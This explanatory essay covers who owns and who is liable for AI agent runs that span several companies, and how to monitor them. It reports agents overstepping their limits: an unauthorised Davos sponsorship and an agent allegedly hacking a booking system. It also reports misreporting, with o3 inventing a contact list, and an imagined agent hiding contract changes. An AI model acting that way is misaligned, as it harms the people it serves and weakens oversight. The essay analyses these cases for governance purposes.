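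Platforms can stop agents faster and more bluntly than anyone else can. Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts, and four agents spent four days looking for it while people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. The search ended only when a person stepped in. After months of similar inventions, the operator banned o3 altogether. A ban like this comes after the damage and has no effect outside the platform.

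The marketplace in the parts order could see that Y had skipped the read-back and could have frozen the sale, but it didn't know what X meant by "deadline". If it earns a fee on each sale, it also has some reason not to freeze sales that look normal. It could still be put in charge, since a reputation for late parts will lose it buyers, but that incentive is weaker than X's and takes longer to have an effect.

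Making each participant responsible for its own segment resembles cloud computing, where the provider secures the cloud and the customer secures whatever it puts there. SiliconANGLE argues that this isn't enough for agents, because a chain of companies now produces decisions and outcomes together. The parts order supports that view, because the misunderstanding arose between two segments.

Segment owners are still necessary. Reid and colleagues recommend linking every agent to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. But even when every agent has an owner, the run as a whole can still lack one.

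Naming a person is a way for one of the companies to do the job, so the choice between companies still has to be made. The danger is that a person with little control over the system may end up absorbing the blame for its failures, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding people to chains of agents to absorb blame.

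A company can test whether the person it names as run owner is able to catch and stop errors. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known errors into the work that reviewers oversee and counting how many they catch. X could give its purchasing manager a few test orders with impossible delivery dates. If the manager misses them, or spots them but needs three signatures to stop an order, the manager is the run owner in name only.

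### The case for whoever put the run together

The strongest case is for putting whoever composed the run in charge of it. Y's vendor can't test its agent against every agent it might work with, but the company that picks Y and Z can find out how each interprets a delivery date, add a check between them, or pick a different agent. Making that company answer for the whole run also gives it a reason to choose carefully. House building often works this way. The general contractor is responsible to the client for the finished house, and the client doesn't have to settle disputes between the electrician and the plumber.

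Tomašev and colleagues apply the same principle to agents. If A gives a task to B, and B gives part of it to C, then B answers to A for the whole task even if C is at fault, and B has to seek its own remedy from C. This is better for the end user than Burgess's Downstream Principle, which leaves final responsibility with whoever accepted the result.

The argument assumes that someone chose the combination. In the parts order, X's agent chose Y, and Z joined later to carry the shipment. Nobody considered the three together. It is even harder to say who chose the combination when agents pick their partners during the run. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central registries can grow large enough, and prefer markets in which agents bid for work. If an agent drops out, the task goes back to auction. The group of agents could then change mid-run with no person involved, and the market's design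 would influence which agents won.

However, X did decide to let its agent choose partners. It could limit the agent to approved sellers, cap its spending, or forbid sellers to pass the work on. A manager can answer for 400 orders a day by answering for the rules that govern them, and X can answer for its agent's choices in the same way. The assumption therefore holds in a weaker form. It is fair to hold X responsible for how its agent selects partners, even though it would be odd to say that X selected Z.

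The argument also assumes that the composer can see the parts, which is less certain. Tomašev and colleagues list several reasons why A may be unable to monitor C: A has no contract with C, B may want to hide its supplier from its customer, and the companies may use different monitoring systems. They propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report, so that A only has to judge how well B monitors C. An independent body could certify B's methods.

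Warnings can still get lost on the way up. Suppose each intermediary notices a real problem and passes it on nine times out of ten, independently of the others. A problem that has to pass through three intermediaries then reaches the top about 73% of the time (0.9³). The signature on B's report doesn't improve this figure, because B can in good faith sign a report that misses the problem.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) is more pessimistic. It compares four kinds of automated decision system by whether they could supply six types of record needed to reconstruct a decision. Systems that follow fixed rules could fully supply five of the six, and systems of agents could supply none. These scores are one researcher's judgements, not measurements of working systems, and zero seems too harsh for companies that keep signed records of their handoffs. But Solozobov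 is right that when agents delegate across commercial boundaries, the evidence connecting a decision to somebody accountable tends to disappear.

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) includes a formal rule for dividing blame for errors among the agents in a delegation chain. Such a rule could be useful after a run has failed, but it isn't enough, because an owner also needs to see the problem while there is time to act.

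To keep long chains under control, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks". At agreed points in the chain, an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything that happens further down, or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. (In practice, the company behind the agent would have to honour that promise.)

Suppose the marketplace had put a firebreak between Y and Z, so that Y's agent had to either check with X or accept full responsibility. If the agent had asked whether X approved of three-day freight from 14 March, X would have spotted the mistake at once. Accepting responsibility is less certain to work. Y might have accepted full responsibility for the order as it understood it, which meant dispatching the parts on 14 March, and it would have kept that promise. This option helps only if Y takes responsibility for X's outcome, because Y then has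 a strong reason to find out what that outcome is.

Firebreaks can't be too frequent either. If every handoff sends a question to X's purchasing manager, the manager will soon approve them all without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want routine work to proceed smoothly, with interruptions where the stakes or the uncertainty are high. But X's order looked routine, so a rule that stops only unusual orders would probably have let it through.

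### Who can act in each setting

How much an owner can do depends on the rules that bind the other agents. When one organisation governs every agent, the composer has all the powers in the list of duties, so there is little reason to look for another owner.

When companies work under shared rules, Reid and colleagues have each company govern its own agents and the shared framework govern what passes between companies. X can tell its agent to ask for an arrival date, but only the marketplace's agreement can oblige Y to give one, and only the marketplace's software can block a sale that lacks one. The composer can still own the run, but it has to rely on the platform for some of its powers.

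Those powers should be in place before anything goes wrong. The agreement must specify who can freeze an order, for how long, and who pays if the freeze was unnecessary. Otherwise X may see the problem in time but spend the remaining days arguing about its right to interfere.

At present, nobody is in a position to take charge of a whole run on the open web, because each company controls only its own agent. It can decide whom the agent deals with, how much it may commit, and when it should break off. Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through tool registries or marketplaces that many agents share. They also find it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it shut down a shared system and interrupted everyone else's business.

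### Two sets of orders over Überlingen

Reid and colleagues use aviation as their model of organisations working safely under shared rules. Aviation also shows what can happen when those rules leave a gap. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane collided over the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

An air traffic controller in Zurich and a device called TCAS were both guiding the planes. The controller worked for the Swiss company Skyguide. TCAS, which was installed on each plane, exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and, if two planes are about to collide, directs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

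The controller noticed the danger with less than a minute left and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS directed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided. If both crews had followed TCAS, the planes would have missed each other.

The knowledge and the power to prevent the collision were in different places. The controller had authority over both planes but didn't know what TCAS had ordered, because the device did not send its instructions to the ground. He was working alone at two screens, and maintenance had disabled some of his equipment. Controllers in the German city of Karlsruhe saw the danger earlier, but they couldn't direct the planes, which were in Zurich's sector and on its radio frequency. They repeatedly tried to phone Zurich and couldn't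 get through. They were unable to use what they knew, somewhat as Z knew the arrival date but didn't know that it mattered.

German investigators later found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now explicitly require crews to follow TCAS even if a controller orders the opposite. The same conflict can arise whenever two parties can intervene in a run. If X tells Y to send the parts early while the marketplace has frozen the sale, Y needs to know in advance which instruction to follow.

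A court in Konstanz then had to decide which state was responsible for the airspace. The planes collided over Germany, but Skyguide had been controlling that area from Switzerland. In 2006 the court ruled that Germany had never validly transferred the task of controlling the airspace, so Germany was responsible for Skyguide's mistakes. Germany appealed, and the parties settled before a higher court resolved the legal questions.

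Everyone involved treated Skyguide as in charge, and it did run daily operations, but formal responsibility turned out to lie with a state that wasn't directing the planes. A company that hands a run to someone else can create the same split if the handover rests only on habit. The new owner should explicitly accept the role and receive the powers that go with it.

The comparison is limited because agents from different companies have no single authority by default. States spent decades building a system in which every piece of controlled airspace is supposed to have one authority at any given moment.

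### An owner for the parts order

X is the best candidate in the parts order. It knew what the order was for, its agent started the run, and it had the most to lose. But it couldn't see Z's booking or hold the shipment. The marketplace could fix this by requiring sellers to pass on the expected arrival date and by letting buyers freeze an order before the goods leave. X's software would then have shown "17 March" next to "needed by 14 March" as soon as Z booked the freight, and a person at X could have called Y.

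If X used a purchasing service, the service could own the run instead, provided it agreed to answer for the parts arriving at the factory and had the right to change the freight. Y could take on the role in the same way, for a higher price. The marketplace would be better as a backup than as the owner. It could freeze an order when the buyer doesn't respond to a warning, but it could only guess how urgently each factory needs its parts.

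Without a marketplace, X would have no right to see Z's booking and no way to hold the shipment. It could still demand a written arrival date before its agent commits to anything, and keep enough spare parts to cover a late delivery. If a missing part would stop the whole production line, it may be wiser to have a person place the order.

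## Who is legally liable when agents of several companies cause harm

An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court can't order it to pay for harm. The court must decide which of the companies and people behind the agents are liable, and the rules depend on the kind of harm. If the harm is only financial, as when X's production line stops, the contract between buyer and seller mostly determines who bears the loss. If someone is injured, tort law (the law of civil wrongs) also applies, and it can make companies liable even if they never dealt with the victim.

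In two variants of the parts order, X makes ventilators and a patient is harmed. In the wrong-valve case, Y's agent records the wrong part number, X builds a ventilator with the wrong valve, and the ventilator injures a patient. In the late-ventilator case, the delay is the same as in the original order, so a hospital gets its ventilator late and a patient is harmed while waiting.

### What X can recover for the lost days

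Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what they did. X and Y therefore can't avoid their obligations under the order just because software placed and accepted it.

Determining what they agreed is harder. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), an English case about a similar misunderstanding, a buyer had agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called Peerless, but two ships had that name and sailed in different months. The buyer meant one and the seller the other, and the buyer did not have to accept the cargo. Under the usual American rule, there is no contract if the parties attach different meanings to an important term and neither has reason to know what the other meant. If only one party has reason to know, the other party's meaning prevails.

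The marketplace's read-back rule helps X, which can argue that Y would have discovered the intended meaning if its agent had confirmed the terms as required. That argument would be much weaker if Y's agent had read the terms back word for word, and the result might then depend on how the parts trade normally uses "deadline".

Even if X wins on the deadline, it may not recover the cost of the stopped production line. In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to the engineers who needed it as a pattern for a new one, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to award the lost profits because the carrier had no reason to know that the delay would keep the mill closed. American sales law has a similar test, which X may fail because Y knew nothing about its production line. X could have protected itself by stating in the order that late delivery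 would stop the line, though it had reason to keep that from Y.

X has no contract with Company Z, so it would normally have to claim from Y. Y could then try to recover the money from Z, but Z shipped the parts as Y asked.

Contract disputes can also raise the question of whether an agent had authority to make a deal. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

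Heyneman had authorised the agent to seek access but not to buy a sponsorship. An unauthorised deal can still bind a principal whose own words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe the agent had authority. It is unclear how much authority a business should assume when an AI agent writes to it in somebody's name.

### Product liability and the missing manufacturer

A company that sells a defective product is generally liable for injuries the defect causes, even if the company was careful. In the wrong-valve case, X manufactured the ventilator and it left the factory defective, so the patient can sue X without knowing that any AI was involved.

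The valve's maker is probably not liable. Under the American component-parts rule, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into the product's design and the integration made the product defective. The valve worked properly, and its maker had no part in putting it into this ventilator.

In the late-ventilator case, the ventilator works, so the patient would have to argue that the software was defective. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, lists these "inconsistent results" among its reasons for a new law.

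If a court accepts that software is a product and treats the three agents as components of one system, each vendor could reply that its own agent was sound and that it never helped to integrate the three. The patient would then need to find whoever assembled the system. Srinivasan points out that the component-parts rule assumes fixed parts that somebody chose in advance, whereas agents may choose one another during a run. A court could call the developer of X's coordinating agent the assembler, but that company never specified Y's or Z's agent, so all three vendors may count as component makers, leaving no manufacturer of the whole system.

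The patient would also have to show that a late shipment of parts caused the injury. A court could well decide the connection is too remote.

### The European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and settles that software is a product, including software that customers use over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

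Only people can claim compensation under the directive, so X cannot claim for its lost production. The patient could claim for physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm. The directive also covers some damage to property and data, but not property used only for work.

The directive's definition of a component includes software that connects to a product. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the product's manufacturer, but only if the connection was within the manufacturer's control, which includes connections the manufacturer authorised or consented to. According to the directive's introductory notes, making a connection technically possible is not enough to show consent. A vendor that lets its agent connect to any other agent over A2A has therefore probably not made all those agents components of its product.

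The patient could instead argue that one agent was itself defective. In deciding this, courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the agent. An agent that routinely misreads ordinary trade terms from other companies' agents might well be found defective.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once an injured person has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. In some situations the court must presume part of the case, unless the defendant proves otherwise:

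| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The defendant fails to disclose the required evidence, the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use |
| The defect caused the harm | The defect is established and typically causes this kind of harm |
| Defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical reasons, and the claimant shows that the point is likely |

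These rules suit one defective product better than three interacting ones. The patient may be able to show that at least one of the three agents was probably defective, but not that any particular one was. The presumption for difficult cases applies to an individual product, so showing that one of the three was probably defective may not be enough.

The disclosure duty has a similar gap. It applies to the defendant, normally the vendor of the agent, but Y may hold the log of what its own agent did with the order. If the vendor never had that log, failing to produce it is poor grounds for a presumption. The patient would have to get the log from Y under national court rules.

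If several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, any one of them can be made to pay the whole amount and then seek a share from the others. Contracts can't remove the injured person's rights. The patient's main difficulty is still proving that each company's product was defective.

The EU AI Act assigns duties to *providers*, which develop AI systems and put them on the market under their own names, and to deployers. Regulators can fine companies that break these duties, but the Act doesn't give an injured person a general right to compensation. (The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.) A breach of the Act can still help the patient, because it may trigger the directive's presumption about mandatory safety rules.

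The Act partly covers chains of companies. A provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. This works when the provider knows its suppliers, but not when an agent finds a partner in a registry during a run. It also wouldn't help with the parts order, which is probably not a high-risk use. In 2026 the EU postponed the main high-risk rules, which were due that August. Systems for sensitive uses such as hiring now have until December 2027 to comply.

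### When a company answers for its agent

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. It is usually not liable for wrongs committed by independent contractors, who control how they do the job, or by employees who leave their work to pursue their own business.

An AI agent is not an employee, so this doctrine applies only by analogy. Courts may not need it, because they can treat the agent's actions as the company's own. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

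Under this approach, Y is liable for its sales agent's mistakes because taking orders was the agent's job. X isn't liable for them because Y is an independent business.

Srinivasan argues that the doctrine fails when agents delegate across companies, because it requires a principal who authorised the specific actions. This seems too strong, since employers are often liable for acts they never approved, or even prohibited, as long as those acts were part of the job.

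The objection is stronger when Y's agent recruits a helper that nobody at Y knows about. For human agents, the law already has a rule like the one Tomašev and colleagues propose. Whoever appoints a helper, or *subagent*, is responsible to the principal for what the helper does. It is less clear whether an injured stranger could hold Y liable for the helper's actions.

### Negligence

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure harmed them. In the United States, a company that has lost only money usually can't win such a claim, so negligence is mainly relevant to the patient.

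Y skipped a required check, which is good evidence of carelessness. X's ambiguous order is weaker evidence, because a person might easily have written the same thing. The vendor of Y's agent could be negligent if it knew the agent often skipped read-backs and sold it anyway.

The law professor Ryan Calo expects negligence to matter more than strict liability in claims against AI makers. He told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable. Claimants would then have to show that a maker was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while the industry is still working out what reasonable care requires.

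An agent's behaviour can also be hard to foresee. Yao describes an approach from the legal scholar Anat Lior that requires only the general kind of failure to be foreseeable, which would cover a misread order. Yao accepts that this approach can establish a duty of care but argues that it doesn't help divide the fault.

Lior also told Axios that courts don't always need to look inside an AI system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. But in the late-ventilator case, the delay shows only that something went wrong somewhere among three companies.

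California's Supreme Court faced a comparable problem in *Ybarra v Spangard* (1944). Ybarra woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't know which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The court allowed him to call on all of them to explain. A court could treat X, Y and Z the same way, since they hold the records and the patient has none. However, the doctors and nurses had all looked after Ybarra while he was unconscious, whereas Y and Z may not have known the patient existed.

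California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording seems to take this defence away from every such defendant, including both X and Y, though Srinivasan objects that the law doesn't specify which company loses it when several companies' systems interact.

AB 316 leaves open how much each company owes. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other companies' fault. Y could therefore argue that X caused the delay by writing an unclear order, but it couldn't argue that nobody is liable because the software acted on its own.

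### Several wrongdoers and one injury

When several companies' wrongs cause a single injury, a court may hold them *jointly and severally liable*. The victim can collect the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can demand contributions from the rest. This protects the victim if one company is bankrupt or hard to find. Many American states have limited the rule because it can make a company pay far more than its share of the fault.

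Suppose a court finds X and Y negligent in the late-ventilator case and assigns 40% of the fault to X and 60% to Y. The patient's damages are $1 million: $600,000 for medical costs and lost income, and $400,000 for pain and suffering. If Y is bankrupt, the amount X has to pay depends on the state's rule:

| Rule | X pays | The patient loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
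| California's rule for negligence | $760,000 | $240,000 |
| Each company pays only its own share | $400,000 | $600,000 |

California applies joint liability to financial losses but not to pain and suffering. X therefore pays all of the $600,000 in financial losses and 40% of the $400,000 for pain and suffering.

In every case, the court must first find X at fault. Srinivasan argues that without a record of what passed between the agents, a claimant will find it nearly impossible to prove which agent caused the harm, and the court will have no evidence for dividing fault. Joint liability partly solves this problem because a patient who proves that X and Y were both at fault doesn't need to prove their exact shares.

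Companies can also be liable for helping one another to do wrong. Yao points to a traditional American rule covering people who act on a common plan, knowingly assist someone else's wrong, or assist a harmful result while breaching their own duty. X, Y and Z shared a task, but selling parts does not amount to a common plan to injure anyone. Only the third category might apply to Y, and only if Y owed the patient a duty.

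### The cases so far

No court seems yet to have divided liability among companies whose agents worked on one task. Cases against several companies usually involve a single AI system. In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her son's suicide, along with Google for its role in developing the technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over defects in the app to proceed, including a claim against Google as the maker of a component. The companies later agreed to settle, so the case won't establish whether Google was liable.

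In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to sue the vendor of hiring software as a legal agent of the employers that used it. Vendors therefore can't assume that only their customers will face claims. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is about whether Perplexity's AI agent may enter Amazon's store. It doesn't address who pays for a mistake that several agents make together.

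More relevant cases may come from agents that break into other companies' systems. Axios reports that an Australian user asked an agent to get him into a fully booked fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. More than a dozen US state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

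### Four ways to allocate the loss

The White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe. But experts doubt whether US law covers agents that go rogue, and Congress is drafting bills, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Several proposals would give courts clearer instructions.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would make any developer, distributor or deployer of a defective frontier model jointly and severally liable for harm it helped to cause. Courts would divide the final cost according to each company's causal role, contribution to the defect, access to information and closeness to the harm. The bill would also void contract terms that make other companies cover a developer's liability. Developers would have to keep safety records and logs for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against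 a developer that failed to produce them.

This would make it easier to sue the developer of a single faulty model. It would help less when a run involves several models, because the bill defines the liable companies as the "value chain" of one model. X and Y could be in the same chain if their agents run on the same model, but they belong to separate chains if the agents run on models from different developers. Their shared liability might then depend on a choice of model that had nothing to do with the mistake.

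A model also has to be defective before anyone is liable under the bill. If both agents followed their instructions and "deadline" was ambiguous, the patient may not be able to show a defect. Critics could add that a small deployer might have to pay all the damages for a large developer's mistake. It could seek a contribution from the developer only after paying the patient, and might have to sue to get it.

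Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose among joint liability, fault-based shares, and a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible. The presumption would give victims an obvious company to sue. It would also encourage that developer to keep good records, since the developer could rebut the presumption by proving that it was not primarily responsible.

But the developer of the coordinating agent is not always the company that chose the partners. X might have told its agent to use the cheapest seller, however unreliable, and claims over X's decision would then go first to the developer. It can also be hard to identify the coordinator. If X's agent assigns the order to Y's agent, which assigns the shipping to Z's, then X's and Y's agents each coordinate part of the run. It would probably be fairer to presume that the deployer that set the coordinating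 agent's rules is liable, although a deployer may have less money to pay damages.

Srinivasan also wants a mandatory record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, who built it, its instructions and its output. The record should also identify the deployer, because the company that built Y's agent may have had nothing to do with the order.

Yao would use the log of a run to find where an agent departed from the task its user had authorised. If the user controlled every step, the AI would count as a tool and ordinary product law would apply. If the user set a goal and the agent chose how to reach it, courts would ask who controlled the means, as they do with contractors. If the agent did something the user never authorised, responsibility would shift towards its developer. Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which says developers should build agents that check their constraints,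 report uncertainty, confirm important steps and keep usable logs.

This works well for the Davos sponsorship, where the log could show when the agent moved from arranging meetings to spending money. It fits the parts order less well, because no agent clearly left its assigned task. X's agent placed an order, Y's accepted it and Z's booked the freight. The log would show the misunderstanding, but Yao's categories describe the relationship between a user and an agent, not between two agents with different principals. The proposed standard is more useful here, because an agent that checks its constraints should ask what "deadline" means.

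Courts would also have to trust logs that the companies facing liability often keep themselves. Even with a complete trace, courts may not be able to tell which agent caused the harm, because researchers' methods for finding the step that caused a failure often identify the wrong one.

Companies can instead allocate losses in advance by contract. The marketplace could require insurance and make the seller pay for delays if its agent skips the read-back. This is quicker than waiting for legislation, and the companies know their business better than a court does. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, suggests assigning the loss to whoever could prevent it most cheaply. Card companies did something similar when they made businesses that hadn't adopted chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards.

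But the patient never signed the marketplace's contract. Two agents that meet on the open web may also have no prior agreement about losses. Powerful companies can also push the risk onto weaker ones. Wagman expects private standards to work well for identity and payments but poorly for liability, because each company writing them would prefer someone else to pay.

### What banks and card companies have decided

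Payment companies can't wait for a test case, because they already have to deal with purchases that customers say they never wanted. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) separates a customer's dispute with a bank from a dispute with the company that provides the agent. It considers the bank's position largely settled. A customer who gives an agent payment credentials is generally responsible for what it does, unless the customer had told the bank that the agent's permission was over or the bank broke its own security procedures. The rules still differ by payment method:

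| US payment | Position if an agent buys the wrong thing |
|---|---|
| Consumer's debit card or bank transfer | The payment usually counts as authorised if the consumer gave the agent the credentials |
| Consumer's credit card | The payment probably counts as authorised, but the consumer can dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed |
| Business payment order, or any wire transfer | The payment binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |
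| Stablecoin (a digital currency tied to an ordinary one) | The buyer normally has no right to reverse the payment |

Another law firm, FBT Gibbons, is less comfortable with the rule for debit cards. Its paper *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* gives the example of a consumer whose agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The consumer gave the agent access but never agreed to that purchase, and the regulation has no category between authorised and unauthorised payments. FBT Gibbons calls this a gap that no regulator has addressed. It also warns that Coinbase's x402 system, which lets agents pay in stablecoins, has no equivalent of a *chargeback*, in which a card issuer takes a disputed payment back from the seller.

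Visa added rules for agents' purchases in April 2026. The rules make the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from the technology company TinyFish. According to Goodwin, Visa also requires the agent's provider to register, verify the customer's instructions, enforce their limits and keep records. In *Security and Trust*, Visa promises to check each purchase against the customer's limits, such as a maximum of $100 for a pair of shoes. This check could stop an agent from spending $150, but not from buying the wrong size for $90.

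Mastercard's public transaction rules still didn't mention agents when FBT Gibbons reviewed them. Mastercard set out its approach to agents in separate programmes, so banks had to work out how rules written for human shoppers applied to agents.

Banks have also begun to cover AI agents in their customer agreements. Under Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), which describes terms in force since 24 November, the bank may block outside AI tools or treat requests made through them "as if they came directly from you". The previous version, Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), similarly made customers responsible for transactions by people they had authorised, "including those you did not want or intend".

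JPMorgan Chase is blocking AI agents from shopping with card details that customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

In April 2026, American Express announced in *The next generation of commerce* that it will "in the future" protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error. The customer must use a registered agent, and the agent must send American Express an authenticated record of what the customer wanted. The promise does not settle whether American Express, the seller or the agent's provider will ultimately bear the loss.

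All these arrangements depend on knowing what the customer asked for. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that six banks want each purchase to carry a record of the customer's instructions. Google's payment protocol already uses signed records of what a customer requested and approved, but Wagman notes that those records can't show whether the agent understood the request. TinyFish found no dispute code specifically for agents in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides, and no place in a dispute file for evidence of how the agent understood its instructions.

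It remains unsettled who is liable in disputes between customers and the companies that provide their agents. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight within the customer's budget and dates, but with only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The customer never asked for a longer connection, but most people would assume that the ticket had to be usable. Goodwin thinks courts will have to decide such disputes case by case, based on what the customer said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

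At a banking conference in November 2026, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Worldpay, which processes payments for sellers, says in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that existing rules handle fraud reasonably well but give no clear answer for misunderstood instructions.

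Sellers may have to pay for some of these misunderstandings. A customer who dislikes what an agent chose has a reason to tell the card issuer that the goods were not as agreed. Goodwin notes that if the issuer refunds the customer, the seller usually bears the loss. Large sellers can use contracts to pass this loss to the agent's provider, but small ones often lack the bargaining power.

A second company's agent makes such disputes harder to resolve. Wagman imagines a family's agent booking flights and accepting a counteroffer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags without saying so. The family authorised the payment, and the airline delivered what its agent had sold. The loss could fall on the family for giving an unclear instruction, on the provider of the family's agent for missing the change, or on the airline for hiding it.

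For now, OpenAI avoids much of this problem by requiring a person to approve every purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, the payment service it launched in November 2026. That approval makes it harder for the customer to deny the purchase, but protects the customer only if the approval screen shows that the bags are missing.

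## Monitors that watch many organisations' agents at once

If Company Y's sales agent reads "deadline" in X's order as the dispatch date, it probably does the same with other buyers' orders. Thirty buyers might each receive one late delivery and blame bad luck. Only someone who can compare the orders would notice the pattern. A *population-level monitor* combines data on many organisations' agents to find patterns that no single organisation can see.

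Even a company with complete records of its own agents can miss such a pattern, because the fault may lie in the combined effect of many agents' actions. Reid and colleagues imagine a market for insurance or energy in which agents shop on behalf of consumers. One seller cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price in response to the surge in demand, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, which raises its price too. A household that checked its own agent's records would find only a series of sensible switches.

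### A small rise in many places

Suppose 16 companies use agents to handle customers' cases, and each agent normally escalates 12% of its cases, meaning that it passes them to a person. One week, each company handles 1,000 cases and its rate rises to 13%. Chance alone makes a rate like this vary from week to week, by a typical amount called the standard error. For a usual rate p and n cases,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000) ≈ 1.03 percentage points

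Each company's rise is therefore about one standard error. A rise at least that large happens by chance in about one week in six, so few managers would investigate.

Together the companies handled 16,000 cases. With 16 times as many cases, the standard error falls to a quarter, about 0.26 points, so the same rise is about 3.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a rise that large about once in 20,000 weeks.

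The calculation assumes the cases are independent. If they come in groups of ten that escalate together, perhaps because ten customers report the same broken product, 16,000 cases carry only as much information as 1,600 independent ones. The pooled rise is then about 1.2 standard errors.

It also assumes a common cause that raises the rate everywhere, such as an update to a model that all 16 companies rent. Pooling can hide a problem that affects only one company. If one company's rate jumps to 16% and the others stay at 12%, the rise is 3.9 standard errors in that company's own data, but the pooled rate rises by only a quarter of a percentage point, or about one standard error. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same effect in AI models that several organisations train together, where the overall average can hide a failure at a few members.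 Each company should therefore keep its own checks alongside a shared monitor.

The usual rate may be uncertain too. If each company had estimated its 12% from only 1,000 earlier cases, the pooled rise would be about 2.7 standard errors. The usual rate can also change over time. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) argues that a fixed baseline is useless because agents drift as they interact. But a monitor that updates its baseline too quickly will miss a slow deterioration, because the baseline will shift along with it.

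Even a clear rise in escalations shows only that something changed. A postal strike could raise them at all 16 companies without any agent being at fault.

### Who runs the monitor

There are three main designs:

| Design | What it sees | What participants disclose | Who may act on an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform monitors its own users | The orders, prices and messages that pass through it | Little beyond normal use, plus their agents' logs if the rules require it | The platform, which can slow, freeze or suspend agents |
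| An independent body collects reports | Whatever its members report, possibly from many platforms | Incident reports or logs, with names removed or access restricted | The body can warn members, but needs their agreement or a law to stop anyone's agent |
| Companies exchange summary statistics | Whether the members' figures look unusual when combined | A test result or a total, but no raw data | Each member, for its own agents, unless they agree otherwise |

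Monitoring by the platform is the quickest to set up because the platform already carries the handoffs. Reid and colleagues suggest that it look for prices that move together, bids that reinforce one another, and sudden switching by many buyers. They also want the platform's rules to require members to share their own monitoring results, because sellers who profit from a pattern have little reason to report it. But the platform can't monitor deals made elsewhere, and on the open web there is no platform between the agents.

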